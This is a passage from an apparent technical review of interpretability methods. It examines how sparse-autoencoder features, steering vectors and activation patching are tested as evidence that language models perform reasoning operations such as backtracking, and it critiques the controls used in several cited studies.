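All four texts contain the wrong product, so a feature for arithmetic errors can't pass as a feature for backtracking. Let $A_{11}$ be a feature's average activation on texts with both the backtracking and the word, $A_{10}$ with the backtracking only, $A_{01}$ with the word only, and $A_{00}$ with neither. The usual summary is the average effect of the operation,

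$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{11} - A_{01}) + (A_{10} - A_{00})\big]$$

Three invented features show why this number is not enough:

| Feature | $A_{11}$ | $A_{10}$ | $A_{01}$ | $A_{00}$ | $E$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detects "wait" | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Tracks backtracking | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Detects "Wait, it is" | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The phrase detector gets a fairly high $E$ of 3 although it doesn't activate on any paraphrase. It is safer to require separately that $A_{10} - A_{00}$ is large and that $A_{01} - A_{00}$ is close to zero. These conditions correspond to the two kinds of counterexample in the study by Ma and colleagues. Unlike those counterexamples, a crossed set is written before researchers look at any feature, and they test every feature on the same texts. They can then rank features on one half of the set and test them on the other, instead of ranking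 them on a confounded contrast and trying to correct the list afterwards.

It also helps to write down in advance what each outcome would mean. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a small study posted on the forum LessWrong, does this for an experiment that varies both the form and the topic of a text. Texts on the same topic but in different forms should activate different features if features follow syntax, and the same features if they follow meaning.

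Replacing "wait" with one unusual word is not enough, because a feature may respond to a whole family of expressions, including phrases like "That is 10 too low" that tend to accompany corrections. Researchers could write the backtracking texts in several vocabularies, rank the features on some of them, and test the features on a vocabulary they had held back. A classifier that sees only word counts should then do no better than chance on the held-back texts. If it does better, the wording still correlates with the reasoning, and no result about features will be convincing.

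Someone also has to check that each text is in the right cell. A short program can do this for arithmetic, where backtracking requires a later number to replace an earlier one. People would have to judge arguments in prose, preferably with marker words such as "wait" blacked out so that the words can't influence them. Some cells will be hard to fill. In the example above, "Wait" without backtracking had to come from a character in the story, because a narrator who writes "Wait" is nearly always about to reconsider something. Some operations may be so closely tied to their wording that no natural text separates the two.

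So far, the model has only read texts it was given. To test it while it generates its own reasoning, researchers could give it the problem and a trace up to "17 × 24 is 398", then sample many continuations. Some will correct the product and some won't. Preventing the model from writing "wait" and similar words, as Galichin and colleagues did for a different purpose, would make it write its corrections in other words. To find what precedes a correction, researchers would also have to vary the problem, since the activations up to "398" are the same in every continuation. They could then compare the activations at the last token of the wrong product between problems where the model usually corrects itself and equally hard ones where it usually doesn't. No marker word has appeared by that point, which removes the most obvious confound from the text. The feature could still be a prediction that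 "wait" will soon appear, however. Comparing runs in which the model could write the word with runs in which it couldn't would help distinguish a feature that predicts the word from one that tracks the reasoning behind the correction.

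## What interventions show about a feature's role

Claim 4 is that changing the feature changes the model's reasoning in the way expected from the operation attributed to it. This claim can be false even if the feature passes every test of wording. For example, a feature might be active whenever the model backtracks, whatever words the model uses, and at no other time, but still be a by-product that no later layer uses.

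### Present, used, influential and in the claimed role

In the invented example, a model writes that 17 × 24 is 398 and then corrects itself. Researchers could establish four different things about a feature that is active at "398":

1. Its activation carries the information that the product is wrong.
2. Later layers use that information when the model picks its next words.
3. Changing the feature changes what the model writes.
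4. The feature makes the model go back to the multiplication, as the label "backtracking" implies.

A model can encode information without using it. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task didn't require, and others in which a probe's accuracy poorly predicted whether the model needed the property.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study computes a direction at each layer for every token in the vocabulary. A small push along the direction for "Spanish" makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand varied texts, to produce the word "Spanish" now or later. When the model read a Spanish passage, this direction was active whatever the task. The researchers then replaced the "Spanish" component of the activations with a "French" one. The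 model now named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Continuing the passage also requires information about its language, which the model presumably took from some other representation. A claim that a model uses a piece of information therefore has to specify the representation and the task.

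The effect of intervening on a feature can also be a poor guide to whether the model uses it. If two features carry the same information, removing only one may not change the output, even though the model was using both. Strongly activating a normally inactive feature that the model never relied on may change the output a great deal.

Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role, which is the difference between items 3 and 4. The accuracy gains that Galichin and colleagues measured from steering would establish only relevance, even if they held up on thousands of problems. Steering can raise accuracy by lengthening the trace, improving the answer's format, or adding one well-placed "Wait".

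### What each intervention can show

Suppose researchers patch a set of features $S$ from a source run into a base run. The effect is the change in the log-probability of an answer $a$:

$$f_i^{\text{patch}} = \begin{cases} f_i^{\text{source}} & i \in S \\ f_i^{\text{base}} & i \notin S \end{cases} \qquad\quad \Delta_S = \log P_{\text{patch}}(a) - \log P_{\text{base}}(a)$$

If patching raises the probability of the answer from 2 to 6 percent, $\Delta_S$ is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The patched values also have to get back into the model. Decoding the whole vector would replace the activation with the SAE's imperfect copy, and that alone could change the answer. It is safer to add only the difference to the original activation:

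$$h' = h + \sum_{i \in S} \big(f_i^{\text{source}} - f_i^{\text{base}}\big)\, d_i$$

Patching each of 65,536 features separately would take 65,536 runs. Attribution patching replaces them with an estimate. It uses the gradient, which measures how fast the log-probability changes as a feature's value changes slightly:

$$\Delta_S \approx \sum_{i \in S} \big(f_i^{\text{source}} - f_i^{\text{base}}\big)\, \frac{\partial \log P(a)}{\partial f_i}$$

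Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each feature, and one backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all features at once. The estimate treats the rest of the model as linear, so it is reliable only for small changes. If a patch would switch on a neuron that is off in the base run, the gradient through that neuron is zero and the estimate misses the effect. Attribution patching is therefore good for shortlisting features, which researchers then have to check by actually patching them. Gradient methods also work without an SAE. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and uses gradients to trace circuits through the neurons.

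| Intervention | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering | Later layers respond to the direction | Whether the model relies on the direction in ordinary runs |
| Ablation | The output of this run depended on the feature | What the feature contributed |
| Patching | Part of the difference between two runs passes through the feature | Which of the differences between the two texts matters |

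A feature can contribute to a model's output even when ablating it has little effect. Hu and colleagues describe work by Rushing and Nanda in which later components partly compensated for removed attention heads, by an amount that varied from input to input. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the model's score for some word, and later layers add back 1.5 once the feature is removed. The measured effect is then 0.5, a quarter of the true contribution. Researchers can prevent this compensation by holding the later components at their values from the original run, but this also blocks any normal effect the feature has through those components.

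Ablation can also overstate a feature's contribution. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts song immediately, but the birds recover from the deficits caused by a permanent lesion of the same region. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits. A language model has no time to recover within a run, so every ablation is like sudden silencing.

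This disturbance is worst when the new activation lies outside the normal range, as it may when researchers steer at twice a feature's maximum. Even zero can be abnormal if the feature is normally active on every token. Patching disturbs the model less because each patched value occurred in a real run, though the combination of old and new values may never occur in one.

### Step-by-step features in a direct-answer run

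In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared two prompts, one with three worked examples followed by a GSM8K problem and the other with only the problem. They tested Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers, and Pythia-2.8B, which has 32. They took the activations at layer 2, at the final token of the prompt, and patched features from the run with worked examples into the run without them. They patched between 1 and 256 of the features that differed most between the two runs, and compared this with patching the same number of random features.

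In the larger model, patching 20 features mostly raised the log-probability of the correct answer. With the larger of two dictionaries, patching only two features raised it by more than 3.2, which multiplies the probability by about 25. In the small model, patching sometimes raised the log-probability and sometimes lowered it, and with the smaller dictionary, patching more features increased the losses. Chen and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompting produces causally effective features, but only in a sufficiently large model.

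However, random features often did better than the top-ranked ones in the larger model. Chen and colleagues give the example of an improvement from 1.2 to 4.3. If both figures are changes in log-probability, the random features multiplied the probability of the answer by about 74 and the top-ranked ones by about 3. They attribute this to useful information being spread over many moderately active features. But in a sparse dictionary, most of 20 random features should be inactive in both runs, so copying their values from one run to the other would have no effect.

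Two details of the method could produce such a result even if there were no reasoning features. Chen and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each prompt type, the same difficulty as in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, so copying a feature's value from one SAE to the other could add an arbitrary direction. They also decode the whole patched vector. If their baseline is the untouched run, each measured change includes the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error, whichever features they patch. Passing the activations through the SAE without swapping any features would show how large that effect is.

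The worked examples show the model what kind of answer to give, and at the final token of the prompt it hasn't written any reasoning yet. The patched features might therefore make every number more likely, including the correct one. Comparing the correct answer with a wrong number of similar size would have tested this.

### Reasoning steps in a base model

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* uses steering to test whether ordinary models can already perform the steps found in reasoning traces. To categorize these steps, the researchers averaged the activations over each of 430,122 sentences from traces, then trained SAEs with only 5 to 50 features on these averages, so that each feature acts as a category. A language model described the function of sentences from each category. Based on ratings also made by a language model, 10 to 20 categories were enough.

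For each category, they searched for a vector that makes the base model more likely to write sentences of that kind when added to the model's activations. They also trained a general "bias" vector on random stretches of traces. In the combined system, the base model writes the text while a reasoning model processes the same text. At each token, the program uses the SAE to find the most active category and adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. It tries several strengths and keeps the resulting token to which the reasoning model assigns the highest probability.

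The best result came from Qwen2.5-32B as the base model and QwQ-32B as the reasoning model:

| System | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
| --- | --- |
| Base model alone | 63.4% |
| With the bias vector only | 76.8% |
| With the bias vector and random vectors | 77.2% |
| With the bias vector and randomly chosen categories | 77.8% |
| Full combination | 84.4% |
| Reasoning model alone | 86.4% |

The full combination closes 91 percent of the gap, but the bias vector alone produces almost two thirds of that gain. According to the study, this vector captures a more self-contained and explanatory style. Using the right vector at the right moment accounts for about 7 points, or 33 to 38 problems out of 500. This difference is too large to attribute to chance, and it is the evidence that the categories matter. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, the full combination raised the score only from 27.8 to 29.6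 percent, while the model's reasoning counterpart scored 79.8 percent.

The researchers argue that 15 vectors can't hold enough information to pick out the right words for hundreds of problems, so the vectors must be activating abilities the base model already has. This argument overlooks the reasoning model, which follows the text throughout and selects among the candidate tokens. Some of its knowledge of the problem can enter through those selections.

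Accuracy also does not test whether the categories are named correctly. If a vector represents checking a result, adding it should produce more checks and leave the amount of planning roughly unchanged. Because the researchers fitted the vectors to the exact words of the traces, a vector could produce more checks by making the words that typically open a check more likely.

### A feature that starts a written solution

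*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), previously titled *Reasoning Beyond Chain-of-Thought*, makes a stronger case for a single feature. He, Xiong and colleagues prompted models for either a direct answer or a step-by-step solution on 1,000 GSM8K training problems. They compared each SAE feature's average activation at the first step of the answer between the two kinds of prompt. They then steered with the features that differed most, one at a time, and kept those that helped. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this left feature 8629, which they activated only at the first generated token, under a prompt that asked for the answer without explanation.

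| Condition | GSM8K accuracy | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompt | 24.5% | 17 |
| Direct prompt, steered with random features | 26.1% | 29 |
| Direct prompt, steered with the difference in means | 68.4% | 88 |
| Direct prompt, steered with feature 8629 | 73.3% | 83 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 79.3% | 234 |

The random features, averaged over ten draws, make it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance at the first token would have the same effect. They are a slightly weak comparison, because He and colleagues had screened feature 8629 for its effect on accuracy but not the random ones. The strength of each intervention also depended on the feature's usual scale, so the interventions may have differed in size.

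A second control, for wording, used a prompt that asked for a restatement of the problem with "First", "Next" and "Therefore" but without any calculation. Feature 8629 was less active with this prompt than with the direct prompt, while prompts such as "Solve the problem carefully" activated it strongly. So the feature doesn't simply respond to a request for long, step-like text.

It could still be a feature for one particular way of starting a response. In an example from He and colleagues, the most likely first tokens without steering are answers such as "16" or "12". With steering, the most likely first token is "Let". Once the model has written "Let", a worked solution is likely to follow, and writing out the steps is known to raise accuracy on such problems. Forcing the model to begin with "Let", without steering, would test this explanation. If accuracy also rose to about 73 percent,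 the first word would be enough to explain the feature's effect. A second test would be to steer the model while preventing it from writing "Let".

He and colleagues also measured the feature's activation without steering. Its highest value in the first 20 steps averaged 0.10 under the step-by-step prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.41, and 0.01 under the direct prompt. If the feature is either off or on at a fixed value, these numbers imply that it is on in only about 6 percent of step-by-step runs. Most of those runs would then produce a worked solution without it, so it is a possible trigger but not the usual one. Its activation was also unrelated to whether the answer was correct. He and colleagues therefore describe it as a signal for entering a reasoning mode, not as a measure of how well the model reasons.

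To test whether models need such features, He and colleagues suppressed 25 of them in another model, Qwen3-4B, throughout its step-by-step answers. Accuracy fell from 61.1 to 12.1 percent on GSM8K, and from 98.8 to 62.8 percent on a logic task about the order of three objects. The answers stayed long, so the model hadn't just gone back to answering directly. But they don't report suppressing 25 other features for comparison, and suppressing that many at every token could damage the model in general.

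GPQA's science questions are a poor choice for the unaffected task because accuracy went from 18.8 to 21.7 percent, and both scores are below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The answers averaged 510 tokens and hardly varied in length, so the model probably reached a length limit before finishing. Some GSM8K answers may have reached the same limit, since suppression increased their average length from 421 to 479 tokens.

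### From Texas to California

All three experiments measure whether a correct answer becomes more or less likely, which many kinds of change could cause. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) tests a much narrower prediction. It uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one side of the pair discussed earlier, to find out whether Claude 3.5 Haiku identifies Texas as an intermediate step or has memorised the link from Dallas to Austin.

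The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose 30 million features reproduce the output of the model's MLPs instead of reconstructing its activations. An attribution graph built from these features estimates how much each one contributes to later features and to the output. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut that bypasses Texas.

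This kind of graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening in the real one. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for saying a capital stayed about as active as before, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for saying a capital, the model gave words that aren't capitals. These results distinguish two roles, since each group of features affected a different part of the answer.

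*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* analyzes a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas, then runs the same analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. Inhibiting the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activating the California ones made the model answer "Sacramento".

If these features hold the state whose capital the model looks up next, replacing the Texas features with California features should make the model say "Sacramento", which is neither in the prompt nor the name of the state the researchers put in. An intervention that merely damaged the model's representation of Texas could have led to any capital, or to nonsense. Making the model say "California" would not have been evidence for a second lookup, because a feature for the word "California" could produce that output.

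One objection is that the California features might contain some "Sacramento" themselves, since they come from a prompt with that answer. The swap also doesn't measure how much of the original "Austin" came through Texas and how much through the shortcut, because a strong enough injection could override both. Lindsey and colleagues needed larger injections when they swapped in places that aren't US states, which suggests that those swaps fit the model's normal processing less well. They also inhibited features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, which goes further than removing them.

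The method also guarantees part of the agreement between graph and experiment, because it holds activations fixed up to a certain layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to the model's output. They chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects, but they also chose which cases to present. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the Dallas result shows that such a step can exist, but not how common it is.

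### Swaps in newer models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* extends this test to later Claude models, using its word directions instead of transcoder features. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing the "spider" component with an "ant" component changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step prompts, with the replacement drawn at random from the same category, the answer implied by the replacement became the most likely one in 54 percent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The effect therefore extends beyond the Dallas example and beyond one older model, though it fails in a sizeable minority of trials.

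The study also tests whether an intermediate direction, such as "ant", works only because it contains some of the answer, "6". If so, swapping the intermediates and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the intermediates took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier, so the model apparently used the animal before computing the number of legs.

In another experiment, the researchers made the same swap, "France" for "China", in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to the one for China. Across countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Countries were the most reliable and number words among the least, perhaps because the model handles small numbers in some other way. A direction that only made one answer more likely couldn't produce the right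 change for different questions.

In one experiment, the researchers built a second representation of each intermediate by averaging the activations over prompts that imply it and subtracting the average over all intermediates, a contrastive method similar to a difference in means. They split this vector into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variance, yet swapping it produced the predicted answer on 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28 percent, and on only 6 percent when the researchers held the relevant word directions at their original values. Most of the information in a contrastive average can therefore be real and reproducible but of little use to the model for the task.

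### Controls for a feature of an operation

A researcher can replace a piece of content such as Texas with California, but backtracking has no obvious counterpart to swap in. The nearest example in the study of word directions involves a choice between two strategies. The prompt listed earlier choices between A and B, ending in A, and described the last outcome as having made the model either happy or sad. Directions for words like "repeat" were active in the happy version, and directions for words like "switch" were active in the sad one. Exchanging them changed the answer from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one. General damage would be unlikely to reverse both choices, although a test with two possible answers is much easier to pass by accident than one where the predicted answer is "Sacramento".

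A similarly demanding set of tests for the invented "backtracking" feature could use the problem in which Ann adds 12 to the product. Researchers would steer the model just after it writes 398.

| Control | Result that supports the label | Explanation that it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random directions of equal size | They don't make the model revise 398 | Any disturbance leads to a revision |
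| Unrelated tasks | Translation and simple recall stay as they were | The intervention damages the model or changes its style |
| Dose and response | Revisions become more frequent as the feature rises through its normal range | The effect exists only at abnormal activations |
| Content-specific prediction | The model recomputes 17 × 24 and gives the bill as 420, not 410 | The feature adds "Wait" or more text |

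Random directions are an easy baseline for a candidate feature to beat. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given direction, so it barely overlaps with the directions that later layers use. Other features from the same layer, active on similar text and scaled to the same length, are a harder comparison, especially if researchers screen them in the same way as the candidate.

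The unrelated tasks should be ones that the model performs well, so that its performance has room to fall. Researchers used such tasks in the study of word directions, where they removed the ten most active word directions at each position. In the strongest version of this intervention, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions were essentially unaffected. Accuracy on GSM8K problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Written steps may therefore hide the effect of an intervention, because the model can read an intermediate result from its own text after researchers have removed it from the activations.

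Researchers can repeat the steering while preventing the model from writing "wait" and similar words. If the model still recomputes the product and uses 408 in the bill, the effect doesn't depend on those words.

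## What different contrasts find for backtracking

Researchers have tried a wider range of contrasts for backtracking than for any other operation. They have compared labelled sentences with the rest of a trace, high stated confidence with low, and final answers with provisional ones. Each comparison gave a direction that changes how often models backtrack, but two of these directions are nearly orthogonal. This is partly because the researchers counted different things as backtracking.

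### Abandoning, rechecking and writing "Wait"

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) defines backtracking as abandoning the current approach and exploring an alternative strategy. A model multiplying 17 by 24 might backtrack by writing, "This is getting messy. I'll take 17 × 25 and subtract 17." When a model rechecks, it keeps its result and tests it, as in "So it is 408. Let me divide 408 by 24." Either passage can begin with "Wait", and so can "Wait, Ann still has to add 12", where the model neither backtracks nor rechecks.

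Published measures often mix these up. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a rubric for mathematics that lists words such as "Wait" and "But" as signs of backtracking, along with changes of method and corrections of earlier calculations. The rubric excludes minor arithmetic corrections, so it is unclear whether the change from 398 to 408 would count. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason by updating internal vectors instead of writing text, so it cannot rely on words. It counts a run as backtracking if one answer option leads for at least three steps, another then leads for at least three, and the model ends on the later one. This happened in 32 percent of runs. In 72 percent of these events, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, which suggests real revision.

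In written traces, revision of that kind is much rarer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, ran eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, found every point where a trace reaches a candidate answer, and compared each candidate with the next. More than 90 percent of the stretches between candidates ended with the same answer as before, and usually less than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate made up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

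Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found the same pattern in three 32-billion-parameter models, on science and general knowledge questions as well as mathematics. Between 84 and 89 percent of runs proposed only one distinct answer, but they proposed it five to nine times on average. "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or a similar word immediately followed more than half of the proposals that weren't the last. Most of these words must therefore have introduced a return to the same answer.

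Most of what a model writes after proposing an answer is thus better described as "rechecking" than "revision". But the figures don't show that models seldom backtrack, because a model can abandon a method before proposing any answer or reach the same answer again by a different method.

The word "wait" serves different functions even within one trace. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts occurrences of the word by whether they come before or after a jump in the probability of the answer. Before the jump, the model usually goes on to reconsider or extend its reasoning, while after it the model mostly double-checks or restates its result. A contrast built on the word would average over both uses.

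### Labelled sentences

Venhoff and colleagues started from labelled reasoning traces, which they collected by giving 500 tasks to three small models trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. The tasks covered ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. GPT-4o divided each trace into passages and labelled each passage with one of six behaviours: restating the task, deduction, adding knowledge, testing examples, expressing uncertainty, and backtracking. They chose the last four as targets for steering and left out restating and deduction because ordinary models do about as much of both.

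For each behaviour they averaged the activations over the labelled passages, up to ten tokens each, together with the token just before each passage. From this they subtracted the average over the full dataset, which also contains the labelled passages. That sounds like a weaker contrast than subtracting only the rest, but it hardly matters. If $\mu_b$ is the average at labelled tokens, $\mu_r$ the average at all others and $p$ the labelled share, then

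$$\mu_b - \big(p\,\mu_b + (1-p)\,\mu_r\big) = (1-p)\,(\mu_b - \mu_r)$$

Only the vector's length changes, and Venhoff and colleagues rescaled every vector to a standard length. But the formula assumes that every token counts equally. They averaged within each trace first, and a trace without backtracking contributes nothing to the backtracking average. If the traces with backtracking came mostly from hard logic problems, the direction would partly reflect that topic.

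They used attribution patching to estimate how much each layer's vector would change the model's next-token probabilities, then chose the layer with the largest effect. They excluded early layers where the vectors resembled token embeddings. For backtracking, this method selected layer 12 in the Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A layer can score high on this measure whether or not the change in the next token leads to backtracking.

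On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector increased the share of text that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking, and subtracting it reduced that share. Vectors for uncertainty and for testing examples had the same effect on their own behaviours. Simple averages therefore give some control over the behaviour, but this result doesn't separate the behaviour from its wording, because the averaged passages include any opening "Wait" and because GPT-4o's labels were used both to build the contrast and to score the outcome. In a riddle whose answer is a map, GPT-4o labelled "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that *displays* cities" as backtracking, although the model is refining its idea as much as abandoning it. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the labels include false positives and false negatives.

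The vectors for backtracking and uncertainty also had a moderate positive cosine similarity. Venhoff and colleagues infer from the steering results that the two are different mechanisms. But two partly overlapping vectors can steer two behaviours even if both vectors act through a shared signal of doubt, so the results don't establish whether the mechanisms are different.

### Thirteen to eight tokens earlier

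Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, used the same labels and the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but averaged activations at various distances from the start of backtracking. At layer 10, the best window was 13 to 8 tokens before the start, usually near the beginning of the previous sentence. A direction computed from that window increased backtracking more than one computed from the backtracking itself.

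At those positions the model hasn't yet written "Wait". Ward and colleagues also take the early position as a sign that the direction is causally relevant to the decision to backtrack. The position alone can't show that, because the sentence before a change of approach often contains a complaint or a doubt, and activations along a direction for doubtful sentences would differ there too.

Ward and colleagues then gave the same traces to the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and computed a direction from its activations. This direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the one from the reasoning model. Galichin and colleagues used a criterion of 0.7 to match SAE features, which these two directions would meet, but found almost none of their 46 reasoning features in the base model. A difference in means can evidently pick up something the two models share that a comparison of individual SAE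 features misses.

Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model increased backtracking about as much as adding the reasoning model's own direction. Adding either direction to the base model did not increase backtracking. The direction therefore can't represent an instruction to backtrack in every model that contains it. Ward and colleagues suggest that it represents a more abstract concept, and that the reasoning model learned during training to respond to it by backtracking. They don't identify the concept, but doubt about the current line of thought would fit.

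To test whether the direction just raises the probability of "Wait", Ward and colleagues multiplied it by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for each word in its vocabulary. The base model's direction had no significant positive score for words containing "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did, but they were less effective for steering. The layer-10 direction therefore does not promote "Wait" directly, though later layers could still convert it into a higher score for the word.

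The outcome measure can't settle this, because it is the share of "wait" and "hmm" among all words. Ward and colleagues checked the word "wait" against GPT-4o's labels, sentence by sentence:

| Steering strength | Sentences with "wait" that GPT-4o also labelled as backtracking | Sentences labelled as backtracking that contain "wait" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 63% | 65% |
| 4 | 63% | 67% |
| 8 | 48% | 68% |
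| 12 | 48% | 63% |

By their own judgment, about 83 percent of the sentences with the word were real backtracking, so GPT-4o seems to be too strict. It labelled some of the sentences it missed as uncertainty instead. But the drop from 63 to 48 percent suggests that strong steering adds the word faster than it adds the behaviour, unless GPT-4o makes more errors on steered text.

Ward and colleagues compared their direction with five other interventions, including the average activation, directions for deduction and for restating the task, and Gaussian noise. Their direction had by far the largest effect, but noise also noticeably raised the share of "Wait", and in the examples they read, the text stayed coherent and seemed to backtrack more. A reasoning model may therefore backtrack partly because its activations are disturbed, regardless of the kind of disturbance.

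### A direction that steers but doesn't detect

Ward and colleagues also used their direction as a detector, measuring how far each activation in an ordinary trace lies along it. The component was positive at tokens throughout the text and didn't consistently coincide with backtracking. The model sometimes backtracked when the component was absent and sometimes didn't when it was present.

A small calculation shows how a direction can control a behaviour that it can't predict. Suppose later layers compute a score $s = w \cdot h$ from the activation $h$, and the model backtracks when $s$ is high. Adding $\alpha v$ changes the score by a fixed amount:

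$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = s + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

The change depends only on how $v$ lies relative to $w$, not on whether $h$ varies along $v$ in ordinary runs. Suppose an activation has two entries and $w = (1, 1)$. The first entry varies between 0 and 4 from one problem to the next. The second is about 1.0 at nearly every token and rises to 1.1 before backtracking. Adding 2 to either entry raises the score by 2, so both directions steer equally well, even though they are at right angles. Only the first is useful as a detector. In an ordinary run, the second entry's rise adds only 0.1 to the score, and steering along it adds twenty times as much.

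Ward and colleagues observed roughly this, including that their direction worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. They hypothesise that the model uses several heuristics to trigger backtracking and that they found one of them.

Conversely, a direction orthogonal to $w$ can detect backtracking well yet have no effect when researchers add it, as with any information that a model encodes but doesn't use.

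### Stated confidence and commitment

Cheng and colleagues compared two contrasts in the same models. They looked only at answer proposals, which are sentences after which the model could stop, such as "Therefore, I think the answer is 408".

For the confidence direction, they cut the trace off after a proposal and added "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They calculated the model's expected rating from its probabilities for the ten digits. They then averaged the activations at the end of the added text for 100 proposals with above-median confidence and subtracted the average for 100 with low confidence, without using any information about what the model did next. For the commitment direction, they compared the last proposal in a trace with earlier ones, at the last token of each proposal, without asking about confidence.

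They then added each direction at the end of a proposal and measured the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or another word from a short list. The table gives the difference between steering one way and steering the other. For stated confidence, the difference is in points on the 0-to-9 scale.

| Model | Backtracking words, confidence direction | Backtracking words, commitment direction | Stated confidence, confidence direction | Stated confidence, commitment direction |
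| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.59 | 0.56 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.65 | 0.64 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

Both directions steer backtracking to about the same degree, but only the confidence direction has much effect on stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two directions in the relevant layers averaged 0.028 and never exceeded 0.122, while confidence directions from five different sets of questions had similarities of at least 0.85 with each other. The direction therefore depended much more on the contrast than on the questions.

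Two controls make the confidence direction more credible. The first tested whether the direction represented position, since confidence tends to rise towards the end of a trace. Cheng and colleagues matched the positions of the two groups, which removed 83 percent of the difference in position but kept 89 percent of the effect on backtracking words. The second tested whether the confidence question was just an indirect way of reading out the next word. For this, they built a third direction from proposals with high and low probability of a backtracking word. It steered those words better than either of the other directions but had little effect on stated confidence, which would be unexpected if confidence and the probability of a backtracking word were the same quantity.

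Individual words also score differently on the two directions. In Olmo 3, the confidence direction has words like "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. The commitment direction has "However" and "But" at one end and the first token of the marker that closes the trace at the other. The commitment direction seems to act much closer to the choice of the next word than the confidence direction does.

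To test how well the directions work as detectors, Cheng and colleagues correlated each direction's natural component with whether a proposal was the last one. The highest possible correlation was 0.87. The commitment direction reached about 0.8 in all three models, as expected, because these labels defined it. The confidence direction reached 0.49 in Olmo 3, 0.64 in Qwen 3 and zero in the distilled model, even though it had its largest effect on backtracking words in the distilled model. Its component in that model still correlated at −0.46 with the probability of a backtracking word, so how well a direction detects depends on whether it has to predict the next word or the end of the reasoning.

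The strongest interventions added a vector as long as the average activation, far beyond any ordinary variation in confidence. Cheng and colleagues say that steering doesn't guarantee that the models naturally use the direction this way. They compared their directions with one another and with changes to the text, but not with random directions of the same length.

With continued steering from an unfinished trace at gentler strengths, adding the confidence direction removed about 4.2 later answer proposals on average and shortened the trace by about 1,300 tokens, while subtracting it added about 4.8 proposals and 2,500 tokens. Accuracy barely changed. The direction therefore controls how often the model returns to its answer, not just which word comes next.

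But more rechecking did not lead to many more corrections. Cheng and colleagues collected wrong proposals on problems that the model could solve in at least one run. Without steering, Olmo 3 went on to reach the right answer in 42 of 260 continuations. With confidence subtracted, at a strength that added about six proposals after an average unfinished answer, it did so in 48. Calling this effect "self-correction" would greatly overstate it, since the intervention mainly changes how much the model rechecks.

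### Starting from the word

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, selected features by their estimated effect on the probability that the next token is "wait", rather than by contrasting texts. The features came from a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that describes the activations of two models with one set of features. This one covered layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama reasoning model and its base model. The researchers ranked all 32,768 features on 620 traces cut off just before the first "wait", and kept the 50 that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

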